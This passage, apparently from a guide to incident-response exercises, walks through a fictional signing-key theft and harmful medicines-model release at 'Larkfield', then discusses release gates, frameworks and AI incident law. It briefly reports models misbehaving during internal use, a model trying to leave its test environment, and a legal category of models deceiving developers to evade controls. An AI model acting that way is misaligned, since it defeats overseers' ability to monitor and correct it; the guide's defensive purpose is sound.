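The players must decide whether to treat the key as stolen, and who can give that order.

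| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stop all signing now | Every release halts, including a security fix for the assistant due this afternoon |
| Keep signing for an hour while the custodian investigates | Larkfield adds more signatures that it may have to check and replace |
| Ask the authority to revoke the certificate now | Unknown, because nobody has listed what would stop working |

All three are defensible, though players who choose revocation should say they are accepting a cost they can't estimate.

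In a similar real incident, GitHub (2023) waited much longer to revoke. On 7 December 2022, it discovered that someone had copied three encrypted signing certificates for two of its applications, GitHub Desktop and the text editor Atom. It cut off the compromised login immediately but revoked the certificates on 2 February, 57 days later. The certificates were password-protected, and GitHub had no evidence of misuse. Two of them would have expired by then anyway, on 4 January and 1 February. Larkfield's key file has no password and its certificate has two years left, so a similar delay would be much harder to justify.

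### 9:40: forty-eight signatures

The facilitator asks the players for a list of everything the key signed in those nine days, and gives them the list once one of them has explained which system it comes from and who has access to that system.

It contains 48 artifacts, and build records account for 46 of them. The other two, a desktop application and a model, both have valid signatures.

Larkfield must decide whether to treat the two files as forgeries or as legitimate files with missing records. The release manager could spend 20 minutes searching for the records, which would avoid disrupting a colleague's legitimate work but would leave any forgery in use for longer. The incident lead could instead order staff to block both files immediately, but if a record then turns up, Larkfield will have interrupted a genuine release.

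An intruder needs only one signature, so a match rate of 96% shouldn't reassure the players. The custodian's card also makes clear that the 48 are a minimum, so the players should speak of "at least two" unexplained files. If they blocked only those two and trusted everything else, they would miss any forgery that the signing server didn't log.

The most useful question at this point is whether either file is in use. If a player asks the serving engineer this, the facilitator should give the next inject early.

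### 10:00: the unexplained model is live

The unexplained model is in the registry as version 12, labeled "approved". It has been answering 10% of requests since 4 p.m. yesterday. The evaluation lead has checked 3,000 of its saved answers and found six dangerously wrong doses, compared with none in 3,000 answers from version 11.

At 150 requests a second, version 12 answers 54,000 an hour. Six dangerous answers in 3,000 works out to about 108 an hour, but six is a small count, so anything from 40 to 235 an hour would be consistent with it.

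If the executive has been called in, she must now decide what to do about version 12. The serving engineer should freeze the rollout at 10% whatever she decides.

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Leave version 12 at 10% while staff investigate | About 108 dangerous answers an hour |
| Move its traffic to version 11 now | No machines are spare, so about one request in ten fails for up to an hour |
| Switch off the whole medicines service | Everyone loses it, including the 90% whose requests go to the safe model |

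The second option could produce up to 54,000 error messages to prevent about 108 dangerous answers, or up to about 500 for each dangerous answer prevented. That would be unreasonable for a model that suggests film titles, but it seems a good trade for medicine doses, because a parent who sees an error can phone a pharmacist.

Someone will probably ask whether the intruder made version 12 or a colleague promoted it without keeping records. The facilitator should say that nobody knows and never reveal more, because users get the same wrong doses either way.

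If version 12 is still answering requests when the break starts at 10:20, the facilitator should tell the players that it will give about 36 additional dangerous answers during the break.

### 10:40: a forged application

A hospital reports that its new copy of Larkfield's assistant is sending documents to an address its security team doesn't recognise. The hospital's computers accepted the installer as genuine. The installer's hash matches that of the unexplained application from the 9:40 list.

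The players now know that somebody has used the key to harm a customer, and must decide whether to ask the authority to revoke the certificate. The authority's duty officer says that revocation would take effect 15 minutes after a request.

Revoking now would stop the forgery from opening on each customer's computer once that computer receives the revocation. It would also stop every genuine copy of the assistant that carries the old signature. Larkfield could instead wait for up to an hour and send customers the forgery's hash so that their security teams can block it, but any customer who misses the message may install the forgery during that hour.

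A careful player will ask what else depends on the certificate. The serving engineer's card contains the answer, but the facilitator shouldn't prompt anyone to ask. If the players order revocation without asking, the facilitator accepts the order and lets them find out what depended on the certificate.

### 11:00: revocation blocks the rollback

If the players ordered revocation, the serving engineer reports that new machines will not load version 11. If they waited, the engineer reports that a test machine configured to treat the certificate as revoked would not load version 11. Version 11's files are unaltered and its answers are safe, but Larkfield signed it with the exposed key.

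Revocation also leaves version 12 running. The machines that serve it checked its signature when they loaded it, and they won't check again until they restart. Sigstore's tool has the same limitation, because it checks signatures only when a workload starts. Immediate revocation would therefore leave the harmful model in service and block its replacement.

At 11:00, 34 machines are running version 11. If the players left version 12 in service, four more are running it. If they ordered the rollback at 10:00 or soon after, those four are still fetching version 11 and will fail the check. Either way, a revocation would leave Larkfield with 34 machines running a safe model at noon, enough for 170 of the 230 requests a second, so about 26% of requests would fail. Keeping version 12 on its four machines would cut that to 17%, so somebody may propose keeping the harmful model in service for the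 extra capacity.

Published guidance doesn't mention this problem. CoSAI's incident framework lists swapping to a safe copy of the model and revoking leaked keys as adjacent containment steps. The second step may refer to access keys rather than signing keys, but a team that followed the list with a signing key could easily revoke it first and block its own rollback.

The players must choose how version 11, or another safe model, will load after revocation. Larkfield's signatures lack trusted timestamps, which would have let machines accept anything signed before the nine days began. The facilitator offers three alternatives.

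### Re-signing with a new key

Larkfield can create a new key and sign version 11 again once the release manager has compared the files with the hashes in the approval record from three weeks ago. The manager needs a copy of that record that the signing server couldn't have changed.

Slides from USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, describe a safe order for the remaining steps: distribute the new public key, start using the new private key, tell machines to distrust the old key, and then delete it. If Larkfield distrusts the old key too early, any machine that hasn't received the new one can't load a model signed with either key.

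Even if each of the 46 machines has only a 1% chance of missing the new public key, there is about a 37% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁶) that at least one will miss it and later refuse a good model. The slides recommend tracking what percentage of the fleet trusts each key. Larkfield should confirm that all 46 machines trust the new key before it revokes the old one.

Serving software can also make the change harder. When Sigstore described its tool, each section of a cluster could have only one validation rule, and the examples listed one signer per rule. Trusting two keys at once might therefore have been awkward.

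In the exercise, all this takes 75 minutes, so new machines could load version 11 from 12:15. Larkfield has to change its key at some point anyway. *PEP 458*, a proposal for protecting downloads from Python's main public software collection, explains that recovering from a compromise is very hard without a way to revoke and replace the trusted key. Re-signing is the most permanent of the three repairs, but 75 minutes is a long time to postpone revocation when a forgery has already reached a hospital.

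### Trusting a fixed list for a time

The serving engineer could set the machines to ignore signatures for now and load only models whose hashes are on a list. The list would need only one entry, for version 11, because, as CoSAI describes, a developer can combine the hashes of a model's files into one root hash that identifies the whole model.

This takes about 20 minutes, mostly for checking the hash against the old approval record and getting a second person to approve the change. Machines that have already fetched version 11 could load it at 11:20, and Larkfield could then revoke the certificate without losing them. The list also blocks forgeries that nobody has found yet, because their hashes aren't on it.

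While the list is in force, though, anyone who can edit it can put a model into service. If one engineer can edit the list alone, or if the intruder can reach the system that stores it, Larkfield has replaced a stolen key with something even easier to misuse. Every edit should require approval from two people and alert the incident lead.

Without an expiry date, a temporary bypass may still be in place next year. But if the list expires at midnight on Sunday and nobody has finished re-signing, every machine that restarts on Monday will fail to load version 11. Larkfield could set the list to expire after three days and page the serving engineer a day before. Extending it should require the executive's approval, because the inconvenience will encourage people to finish re-signing.

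### Keeping a rollback model under another key

Larkfield also has version 9, which it signed eight months ago with a separate key and has kept in reserve. The serving machines already trust that key, and revoking the exposed certificate doesn't affect it. But the machines would need an hour to fetch version 9's files, so version 9 couldn't take traffic until noon. It also lacks information on 40 medicines that doctors have started prescribing since Larkfield signed it.

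Something similar happened when GitHub revoked the exposed certificates it had used to sign Atom versions 1.63.0 and 1.63.1. Both versions stopped working, and users who wanted to keep the editor had to download an earlier one, though GitHub didn't present that earlier version as a planned reserve. For GitHub Desktop, GitHub published a new version on 4 January, about four weeks before revocation, signed with new certificates, and users had to update to it.

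A second key protects the rollback but gives thieves another target. Suppose each key has an independent 5% chance of theft in a year. The chance that Larkfield loses both, and has no model with a trustworthy signature to roll back to, is 0.05², or 0.25%, which is 20 times lower than with one key. But if the machines accept either key for any model, a thief needs only one of them to sign a forged model, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly twice the chance with one key.

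Larkfield can keep most of the benefit without doubling the other risk. It can store the rollback key offline, where the chance of theft should be below 5%. The Update Framework follows a similar principle by placing little trust in keys that are online or used automatically. Larkfield could also configure the machines to accept the rollback key only after two people have switched them into a rollback mode.

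The reserve model also needs upkeep. After each successful promotion, somebody has to sign the outgoing model with the offline key and store its files close to the machines. If this is too much trouble, people will put it off, as they did at Larkfield, where the reserve was eight months old.

### Choosing between them

| Way out | New machines can run a safe model from | How a bad model could still load | How a good model could fail to load |
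|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sign version 11 with a new key | 12:15 | Staff sign an altered copy, or the intruder reaches the new key | A machine missed the new public key |
| Trust a fixed list of hashes | 11:20 | Someone adds it to the list | The list expires, or nobody has added a model that Larkfield needs |
| Load version 9, signed with a separate key | 12:00 | Someone steals the second key | Version 9's files are missing or damaged |

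On these facts, the players' best course is probably to put the fixed list in place, shut down version 12, revoke the certificate, and then re-sign version 11 with a new key over the following day. Once every machine trusts the new key, the players can remove the list. This protects hospitals from the forged application soonest, and the list is a risk for only a day or so.

A different company could reasonably choose otherwise. If one administrator controls every setting on the serving machines and might be the intruder, the list is worthless, and an outdated model signed with an offline key is much safer. Re-signing from the start is also defensible, provided the players can say what they will do about the forgery until 12:15.

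### 11:20: two groups need opposite instructions

A journalist has heard about the forged assistant and will publish at noon. The hospital has also asked which of its patients' families may have received wrong doses. Version 12 answered roughly 750,000 requests from 4 p.m. yesterday to 10 a.m. today, and about 1,500 of those answers may have been dangerous. Three hospitals run the medicines model on their own servers, and one of them installed version 12 this morning.

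The players have to decide what to tell whom before noon, and who approves the wording.

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tell all customers about both problems now | Some details may be wrong, and customers may stop using software that is safe |
| Tell hospitals about the doses now, and everyone else about the forgery at 11:50 | Other customers may install the forgery during that half hour |
| Answer only the hospital and the journalist until staff have checked the facts | Customers may learn about the forgery from the news, and families may act on wrong doses in the meantime |

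The third option is defensible for the forged application, though only for a few minutes. It isn't defensible for the doses, because a family that already has a wrong answer can't wait for Larkfield to finish investigating.

The communications lead's card could lead them to tell every customer to "install the latest version." That is right for desktop assistant users once Larkfield has published a re-signed version. But a hospital with its own copy of the model has to go back to version 11, because the latest version, 12, is giving wrong doses. Like GitHub with its two applications, Larkfield must tell one group to upgrade and the other to downgrade, so it needs a separate message for each.

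The lawyer has to decide when the 24 hours in the hospital contracts began. The evaluation lead confirmed the wrong doses by 10:00, so the safest answer is that notice is due by 10:00 tomorrow at the latest. CoSAI notes that legal deadlines for reporting incidents also vary between jurisdictions and industries. A lawyer who can't recall them all should say so and record who will check.

### The scoring sheet

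The data collector fills in the sheet during the exercise, with times from the clock on the wall. Larkfield chose the targets itself. The last column shows results from an imagined run.

| Measure | Target | Sample result |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes from 9:20 until the players name someone with authority to stop signing, and that person accepts | 5 | 17 |
| Could the players produce the list of signed artifacts? | Yes, from a system they can open in the room | Yes, in 6 minutes |
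| Minutes from 9:40 until somebody asks whether an unexplained file is in use | 5 | 8 |
| Minutes from 10:00 until somebody orders version 12 out of service | 10 | 14 |
| Did anyone ask what revocation would break before ordering it? | Yes | No |
| Could anyone find out what share of serving machines trusts each key? | Yes | No |
| Claims about Larkfield's systems that somebody present had seen work | All | 4 of 11 |
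| Was the draft message right for every group of customers? | Yes | No |

Players earn no marks on the sheet for choosing a particular option, because every listed option has some merit. The data collector should instead record whether the players stated the downsides of their choice before making it.

A single score would hide too much. In the sample run, the players found the signing list quickly, but that doesn't make up for a revocation order that would have blocked their own rollback. Comparing the next run with this one line by line would be more useful, as long as the facilitator changes the scenario, because players who remember this one will ask about the revocation list at 9:20.

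### A sample after-action report

CoSAI advises holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. An exercise leaves less to investigate, so Larkfield could finish its report within a week. This sample report is also invented and is based on the scoring sheet results.

The first finding was that nobody knew who could halt signing. The incident lead and the key custodian each waited for the other, and 17 minutes passed before anyone called in the executive.

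The second finding was that version 12 went live without test results. It had a valid signature and an "approved" label, and nobody in the room could name anything else the deployment software would have checked.

Finding 3 is that the incident lead ordered revocation at 10:52 without knowing it would stop version 11 from loading. Larkfield had no tested way to load a safe model after losing its signing key.

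Finding 4 was that the draft customer message told everyone to install the latest version. The three hospitals with their own copies of the model would therefore have installed version 12 or kept it.

| Finding | Who must fix what, and by when | Functional drill that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority to stop signing | The executive names one person and two deputies within 7 days | Stop-signing drill: page a deputy at an unannounced hour and time how long it takes to disable signing on a duplicate server |
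| 2. Promotion without test results | The release manager makes deployment depend on test results for the exact hash within 30 days | Unapproved-model drill: on a duplicate pipeline, try to promote a harmless model that has a valid signature and an "approved" label but no test results |
| 3. Revocation blocks rollback | The serving engineer and key custodian build and document the fixed list within 14 days, and a separately signed reserve within 60 | Revoked-key rollback drill: on duplicate machines, mark the certificate as revoked, restart them all and time how long version 11 takes to answer a request |
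| 4. Wrong instructions to customers | The communications lead writes separate messages for each product and type of customer within 14 days | Customer-notice drill: send a clearly marked test message to hospitals that have agreed to take part, and count how many install the right version on a test machine within two hours |

Larkfield should run the revoked-key rollback drill first, as soon as the fixed list is ready. Until the drill succeeds, the key custodian should keep a note next to the revocation instructions to call the serving engineer before contacting the authority.

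## How exercise findings should change release decisions

Larkfield's sample report ends with four findings, each with an owner and a due date. But nothing in the report stops the company from releasing another medicines model while all four are still open. Finding 2, that a model can go live without test results, has a 30-day deadline. If Larkfield releases a model every two weeks, two more will go out before the fix is due.

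A finding changes release decisions when it becomes a release gate, a condition a model or application must meet before promotion. Finding 3, that revoking the stolen key would have blocked the rollback, is a useful example of this process because no single repair fixes the problem.

### From finding to rule

Larkfield first has to decide how serious the finding is. Anthropic has proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Two cover what the attacker gains, which depends on how much the jailbreak lets them do beyond what existing tools allow and how many tasks it works for. The other two cover how soon it could cause harm, which depends on how much effort an attack takes and how easily people can find the technique.

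With small changes, these criteria suit exercise findings. Larkfield can ask how much harm the fault could do, how many products it affects, how easily it could happen, and how long it might go unnoticed. Finding 3 scores badly on all four. About a quarter of medicine requests would have failed at noon, and every model signed with that key had the same problem. A single well-meant order could cause it, and nobody would have known until a new machine failed to load a model. Someone other than the person responsible for the repair should score the findings.

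The finding then needs one owner. The sample report assigns it to both the serving engineer and the key custodian, and each could easily wait for the other to act, as the incident lead and the custodian did during the exercise. The serving engineer should own it, with the custodian's help.

Larkfield's report should state what happens if the fixed list of trusted models isn't ready by the deadline on day 15. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical" capability. On 18 August 2026, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical under the existing framework. The company had been strengthening its safeguards, so the late update may have done no harm.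 But OpenAI had only stated an expectation, which didn't require it to stop anything if the update was late.

Larkfield also needs an interim restriction, because the fault remains during those 14 days. It could limit any new model to 10% of traffic, so that most machines would still be running the old model and wouldn't need it reloaded after a revocation. The restriction should have an end date. City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, distinguishes between emergency workarounds, which staff remove in four hours, temporary workarounds, which they remove in two weeks, and permanent solutions. Staff who don't know which kind of restriction they have may keep it for years or drop it after a week.

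The retest is the revoked-key rollback drill, and Larkfield should set the pass mark beforehand. For example, version 11 might have to answer a request within 30 minutes on every duplicate machine. One success is weak evidence, because a repair that fails one time in five would still pass a single drill 80% of the time. Its chance of passing every drill would fall below 5% only after 14 drills (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%), assuming the runs are independent. Assembling the staff 14 times is impractical, but a script can restart the duplicate machines every night for two weeks, and staff need to practise only the steps they carry out themselves.

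Somebody other than the owner should close the finding. The serving engineer who owns it wants to meet the deadline and will naturally read an ambiguous result as a pass. The release manager could close it using the drill's logs.

Larkfield may also decide not to fix a fault. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current version of the US government's guide to incident response, lists four responses to a risk: accept it, reduce it, transfer part of it to someone else, or avoid it. Accepting a risk can be sensible if the repair would cost more than the fault ever could. The executive should sign that decision and set a date for reconsidering it, so that a finding isn't accepted merely because people stopped discussing it.

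Larkfield ends up with a rule that no model may take more than 10% of traffic unless a revoked-key rollback drill has succeeded on the current serving software in the past 90 days. The deployment software can enforce this by looking up the date and software version of the last successful drill. CoSAI similarly advises companies to feed lessons into their CI/CD controls, the automatic checks that software passes before release. The drawback of Larkfield's rule is that every change to the serving software now calls for another drill. The 90-day limit is also arbitrary, and Larkfield should shorten it if drills keep failing.

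OpenAI went through much of this sequence in 2026, although it started from real use of a model rather than an exercise. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had built for long tasks and was using internally on a limited scale. Staff saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so the company paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that could pause a session. When OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, it caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones it missed were all of low severity by the company's account. OpenAI then restored limited access.

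This is a good model for Larkfield, but a repair is likely to do well on the failures it was built from, so the retest should also include failures its builders haven't seen.

### Block, restrict or track

Few findings are serious enough to stop a release. If every out-of-date phone number blocked one, Larkfield would be more likely to stop keeping phone lists than to stop releasing software. It can sort findings by asking how much the next release would add to the danger and whether a temporary limit would be enough to control it.

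| Response | Example for keys | Example for models |
|---|---|---|
| Block the next release | An outsider may still be able to use the signing key | The deployment software will promote a model that has no test results |
| Restrict the next release | Revocation works, but nobody knows how to reach customers whose computers are offline, so the new version goes only to customers who are online | A rollback takes six hours at peak traffic, so a new model stays at 10% until a drill takes less than one |
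| Track the finding | The inventory still lists an old key that no software trusts | Two teams use different names for the same model version |

In the first row, every new release makes the problem worse, because each genuine file Larkfield signs with a key that an outsider can use is another it will have to sign again. In the second row, the release is acceptable as long as few people depend on it. Findings in the last row still need an owner and a date, because two names for one model could eventually lead somebody to promote the wrong model.

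Blocking a release can also do harm. If the next release of the desktop assistant fixes a security hole, delaying it over a possible danger leaves customers exposed to a known one. Larkfield could let two senior people approve an emergency release, provided it contains only the fix and they record which finding they are overriding. If the finding concerns the signing key, the company should sign the fix with a new key.

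Blocking a release does not fix the model already in service. If an exercise shows that nobody receives alerts from the filter for dangerous doses, the fault affects the live model as well as the next one. For every serious finding, the report should state what will be done about the current version, which may need a lower traffic limit or a person to watch the alerts.

A company can use more than one of these responses at once. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. It blocked the most dangerous activity and restricted the rest. A complete stop would have been simpler, but it would have left the company with less evidence for deciding when to restart.

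### What the frameworks ask for

Published frameworks give Larkfield more help with holding exercises than with acting on the results.

NIST's guide builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, the agency's list of outcomes that a well-protected organisation should achieve. One outcome is that the organisation identifies improvements from security tests and exercises, including some run with its suppliers. NIST rates this outcome "High" priority, meaning it is a core part of incident response for most organisations.

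The guide labels its advice as recommendations, considerations or notes, and the entry on exercises contains only notes. According to one note, exercises may provide useful information and prepare staff and outside partners. The neighbouring entries, by contrast, recommend that organisations periodically evaluate how well their incident response works and update their plans when they find a need for significant improvement. An organisation could follow every explicit recommendation in these entries without holding a tabletop exercise, though it would find it hard to claim that it had achieved the outcome.

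CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises with rotating scenarios and staff from different departments, along with technical drills that test containment and recovery. Reviews should be blameless, focusing on faults in the system rather than on punishing someone. They should produce actions with owners and deadlines, and the company should track each action until it is closed. CoSAI doesn't recommend holding back a release while a serious action is open, so Larkfield would have to add that rule.

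San José's template calls for less frequent tabletop exercises, at least one a year. It also calls for a follow-up plan with due dates and assignments after an incident. These terms become policy at an agency that adopts the template, whereas CoSAI's advice is not binding.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included "safety drills" to test how well the company coped with emergencies. A forum post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the drills, but the April 2025 version of the framework gave them lower priority. OpenAI said it was turning to a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they worked.

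Red-teaming and drills find different faults. A red team can show that an alert fires when a model tries to leave its test environment, but it won't necessarily show what the person on call does with the alert, which is where OpenAI's response failed before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. There was still a reasonable argument for the change, because red-teaming can happen every day, while a drill occupies senior people for an afternoon.

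Some other provisions of the framework come close to requiring a rehearsal. For highly capable models, OpenAI requires a formal process for changing its systems, including procedures for rolling back to an earlier state, but it doesn't require anyone to practise them. An appendix gives examples of evidence that human oversight works, including a study showing that people with the relevant expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. A good functional drill could supply this evidence. However, the appendix is only illustrative, and the framework covers severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so it would not apply to a model that flatters its users or gives the wrong dose for a child.

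Anthropic made a firmer promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced. It committed to run exercises to check that it was ready for incidents such as a security breach involving model weights or a severe jailbreak.

A safety case may be the best place for exercise results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

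Suppose Larkfield's safety case for the medicines model claims that wrong doses will reach few people because the company can withdraw the model within an hour. If withdrawal takes six hours in a drill, that claim is false and the argument for release fails. The approvers would then have to find a different safeguard or reduce the number of users. Because the argument depended on the response time, the finding affects the release even if no separate rule makes it binding. This works only if somebody has written the response time into the safety case.

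### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI mostly concern reports of real incidents. An exercise finding isn't an incident, so Larkfield wouldn't have to report that its players failed to find the executive for 17 minutes.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to the most serious safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to practise. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It describes an incident response plan, under which OpenAI may hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed". It also mentions red-teaming, but it includes no tabletop exercise or response drill. OpenAI evidently doesn't think either set of rules requires a rehearsal.

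These laws are aimed at the developers of the largest models, and Larkfield's model would probably be too small. But suppose Larkfield had trained one that was large enough.

SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
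- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

OpenAI puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

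New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators amended it to follow California's law more closely, so the two laws should usually require developers to report similar incidents.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and violations of rules that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. The safety chapter of the code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

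| Rules | Stolen signing key, no known misuse | Harmful model, rolled back within a day |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Usually no, even if a wrong dose injures someone |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably no | Probably no, for the same reasons |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Arguable, if the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Yes if somebody died or suffered serious harm, otherwise probably no |

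California's law doesn't cover the theft of a signing key if nothing follows from it, because a key isn't a set of model weights and nobody has been injured. It is less clear whether European law covers the theft. A key that signs only the desktop assistant has little to do with a model, but a thief with a key that signs models could put a model into service.

For the harmful model, what happened before the rollback matters more than how fast the rollback was. If a child was seriously hurt in the first hour, the European duty applies even if the model was rolled back by evening. In California, whether a duty applies may depend on the cause. An injury caused by an ordinary training mistake fits none of the four categories, but the same injury falls under the first category if it resulted from an intruder altering the weights.

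The worked exercise deliberately never reveals who made version 12, so its lawyer would have to prepare for a report without knowing whether one was due. This is realistic because a deadline can pass while the investigation continues. The facilitator could add an inject at 11:40 in which a hospital confirms an injury, and ask the lawyer which deadlines have just started.

Other duties may fall due sooner. Larkfield's hospital contracts give it 24 hours, less than most of these deadlines. The forged assistant also sent a hospital's documents to a stranger, which could trigger the personal data laws that CoSAI lists, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the breach notification laws of all 50 US states. Legislators are still revising AI rules, so the lawyer should check the current texts before each exercise.

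Larkfield shouldn't use the legal definitions to decide what to learn from. San José's template counts even a minor, easily remedied inconvenience as harm. It also counts near harms, where an AI system could easily have caused harm but something outside it intervened, unless that protection was put there for the purpose. If a filter built to catch dangerous doses caught 5,000 of them in a day, San José wouldn't classify that as a near harm. Larkfield should still record it, since the filter may not catch the next 5,000.

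### Whether findings should bind

If exercise findings were binding, a serious one would block or restrict the next release until someone other than the finding's owner closed it. The main reason to make them binding is that teams tend to set advice aside when it threatens a launch date. Repairs need the same engineers as the next model, and customers are waiting only for the model. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update after deciding that favourable numbers outweighed its testers' unease. An advisory finding from an exercise three months earlier would be even easier to dismiss, because nothing would have gone wrong yet.

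The argument against letting bad exercise results delay a launch is that people will respond to the rule. Planners will have a reason to choose a scenario that the company can handle. The data collector will have a reason to write "the group discussed authority to revoke" when nobody knew who had it. Players may also be less willing to admit that they have never opened the signing server. CoSAI recommends blameless reviews for a related reason, but staff may not believe that a review is blameless if it has just delayed their colleagues' launch.

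A small calculation shows how much concealment it would take to cancel the benefit. Suppose an advisory exercise records ten faults and the company fixes half of them. If findings were binding, it would fix 90% of whatever the report contained:

- with all ten faults in the report, it fixes nine
- with six, it fixes 5.4 on average, slightly more than under the advisory system
- with five, it fixes 4.5, slightly fewer

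On these invented figures, binding findings are worth having unless they cause people to hide about half of what they see. This count is too simple, though, because people have most reason to hide the worst faults, which are the ones that would block a release. The advisory system has the same bias, since a busy company usually puts off the expensive repairs. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger.

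Larkfield can reduce the conflict by requiring the executive to decide before each release whether to fix, restrict or accept each serious finding, and to sign that decision. Players could then speak freely without automatically stopping a release, and nobody could ignore their findings by doing nothing.

This process fails if the executive signs off on every risk. The same could happen at OpenAI, where leadership has the final say on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and can decide without the group, though the board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions. Larkfield's board should at least see how many of the serious findings the executive has accepted as risks. If the executive has accepted nine out of ten, the findings are only advisory in practice.

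Before the exercise, Larkfield should choose a few release conditions to enforce automatically, so that nobody has to argue over them the day before a launch. For example, the deployment software can refuse any model that has no test results for its exact hash, regardless of the data collector's notes. This also helps keep the notes candid, because people have less reason to soften them when they don't determine whether a model is released.

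### An outsider who chooses the scenario

An outside auditor could make easy scenarios less likely. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, and a company that already has to pay for an auditor could ask it to do this too.

Larkfield and the auditor could agree on a list of 12 scenarios covering each key, each platform and each way a bad model could go live, and the auditor could draw two at random. The auditor then wouldn't have to invent a scenario, which would be hard for someone who doesn't know the pipeline. If Larkfield had prepared for only four of the 12, the chance that both draws would be among those four is 4/12 × 3/11, or about 9%. The company would do better to prepare for all 12, and that preparation may be worth more than the exercise.

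Auditors have an incentive not to be too difficult, because the company chooses and pays them. They may also be better at checking documents than systems. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield has a rollback procedure, that the right person approved it and that staff reviewed it in March, without learning that the rollback script stopped working in April. Players are also likely to be more guarded when a stranger is taking notes.

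One solution is for the auditor to choose the scenario and attend the drills but not the tabletop discussion. In a drill, the logs record how long the rollback took, so participants gain little by guarding what they say. The auditor would receive the findings from the discussion and could later check whether Larkfield had closed them, without learning who said what.

### How much to publish

San José's template distinguishes the general characteristics of an incident, which may be safe to release, from details of the vulnerabilities, which could help an attacker. For exercises, it also matters whether the company has fixed the fault. Publishing the finding that only one person can revoke Larkfield's key, and that she doesn't work on Sundays, is dangerous until Larkfield has appointed two deputies and fairly harmless afterwards.

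Larkfield could therefore immediately publish the kind of scenario, the roles that took part, how long the group took to agree on who was in charge, and how long the last rollback drill took on each platform. These would fit next to the test scores in the safety document that accompanies a new model. Descriptions of particular faults can wait until the faults are fixed. Names, key locations and alert thresholds should stay private even then, because an intruder could use them against the repaired system.

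Larkfield can share findings in confidence with readers who need to know more than the public does. A hospital that runs its own copy of the medicines model should know straight away if Larkfield has no reliable way to warn it about a bad version, and Amazon should know about any fault in the steps it shares with Larkfield.

Publication could also bring back the pressure to find few problems. If newspapers compare developers by their number of serious findings, the one with the easiest exercises will look best. Larkfield would do better to publish how quickly it closed its findings, with a short account of one it has fixed. For example, it could report that it rehearsed the loss of a signing key in May, discovered that revoking the key would have prevented it from restoring a safe model, and repaired the fault in June. This would give a thief almost no useful information but might prompt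 another developer to check its own servers.
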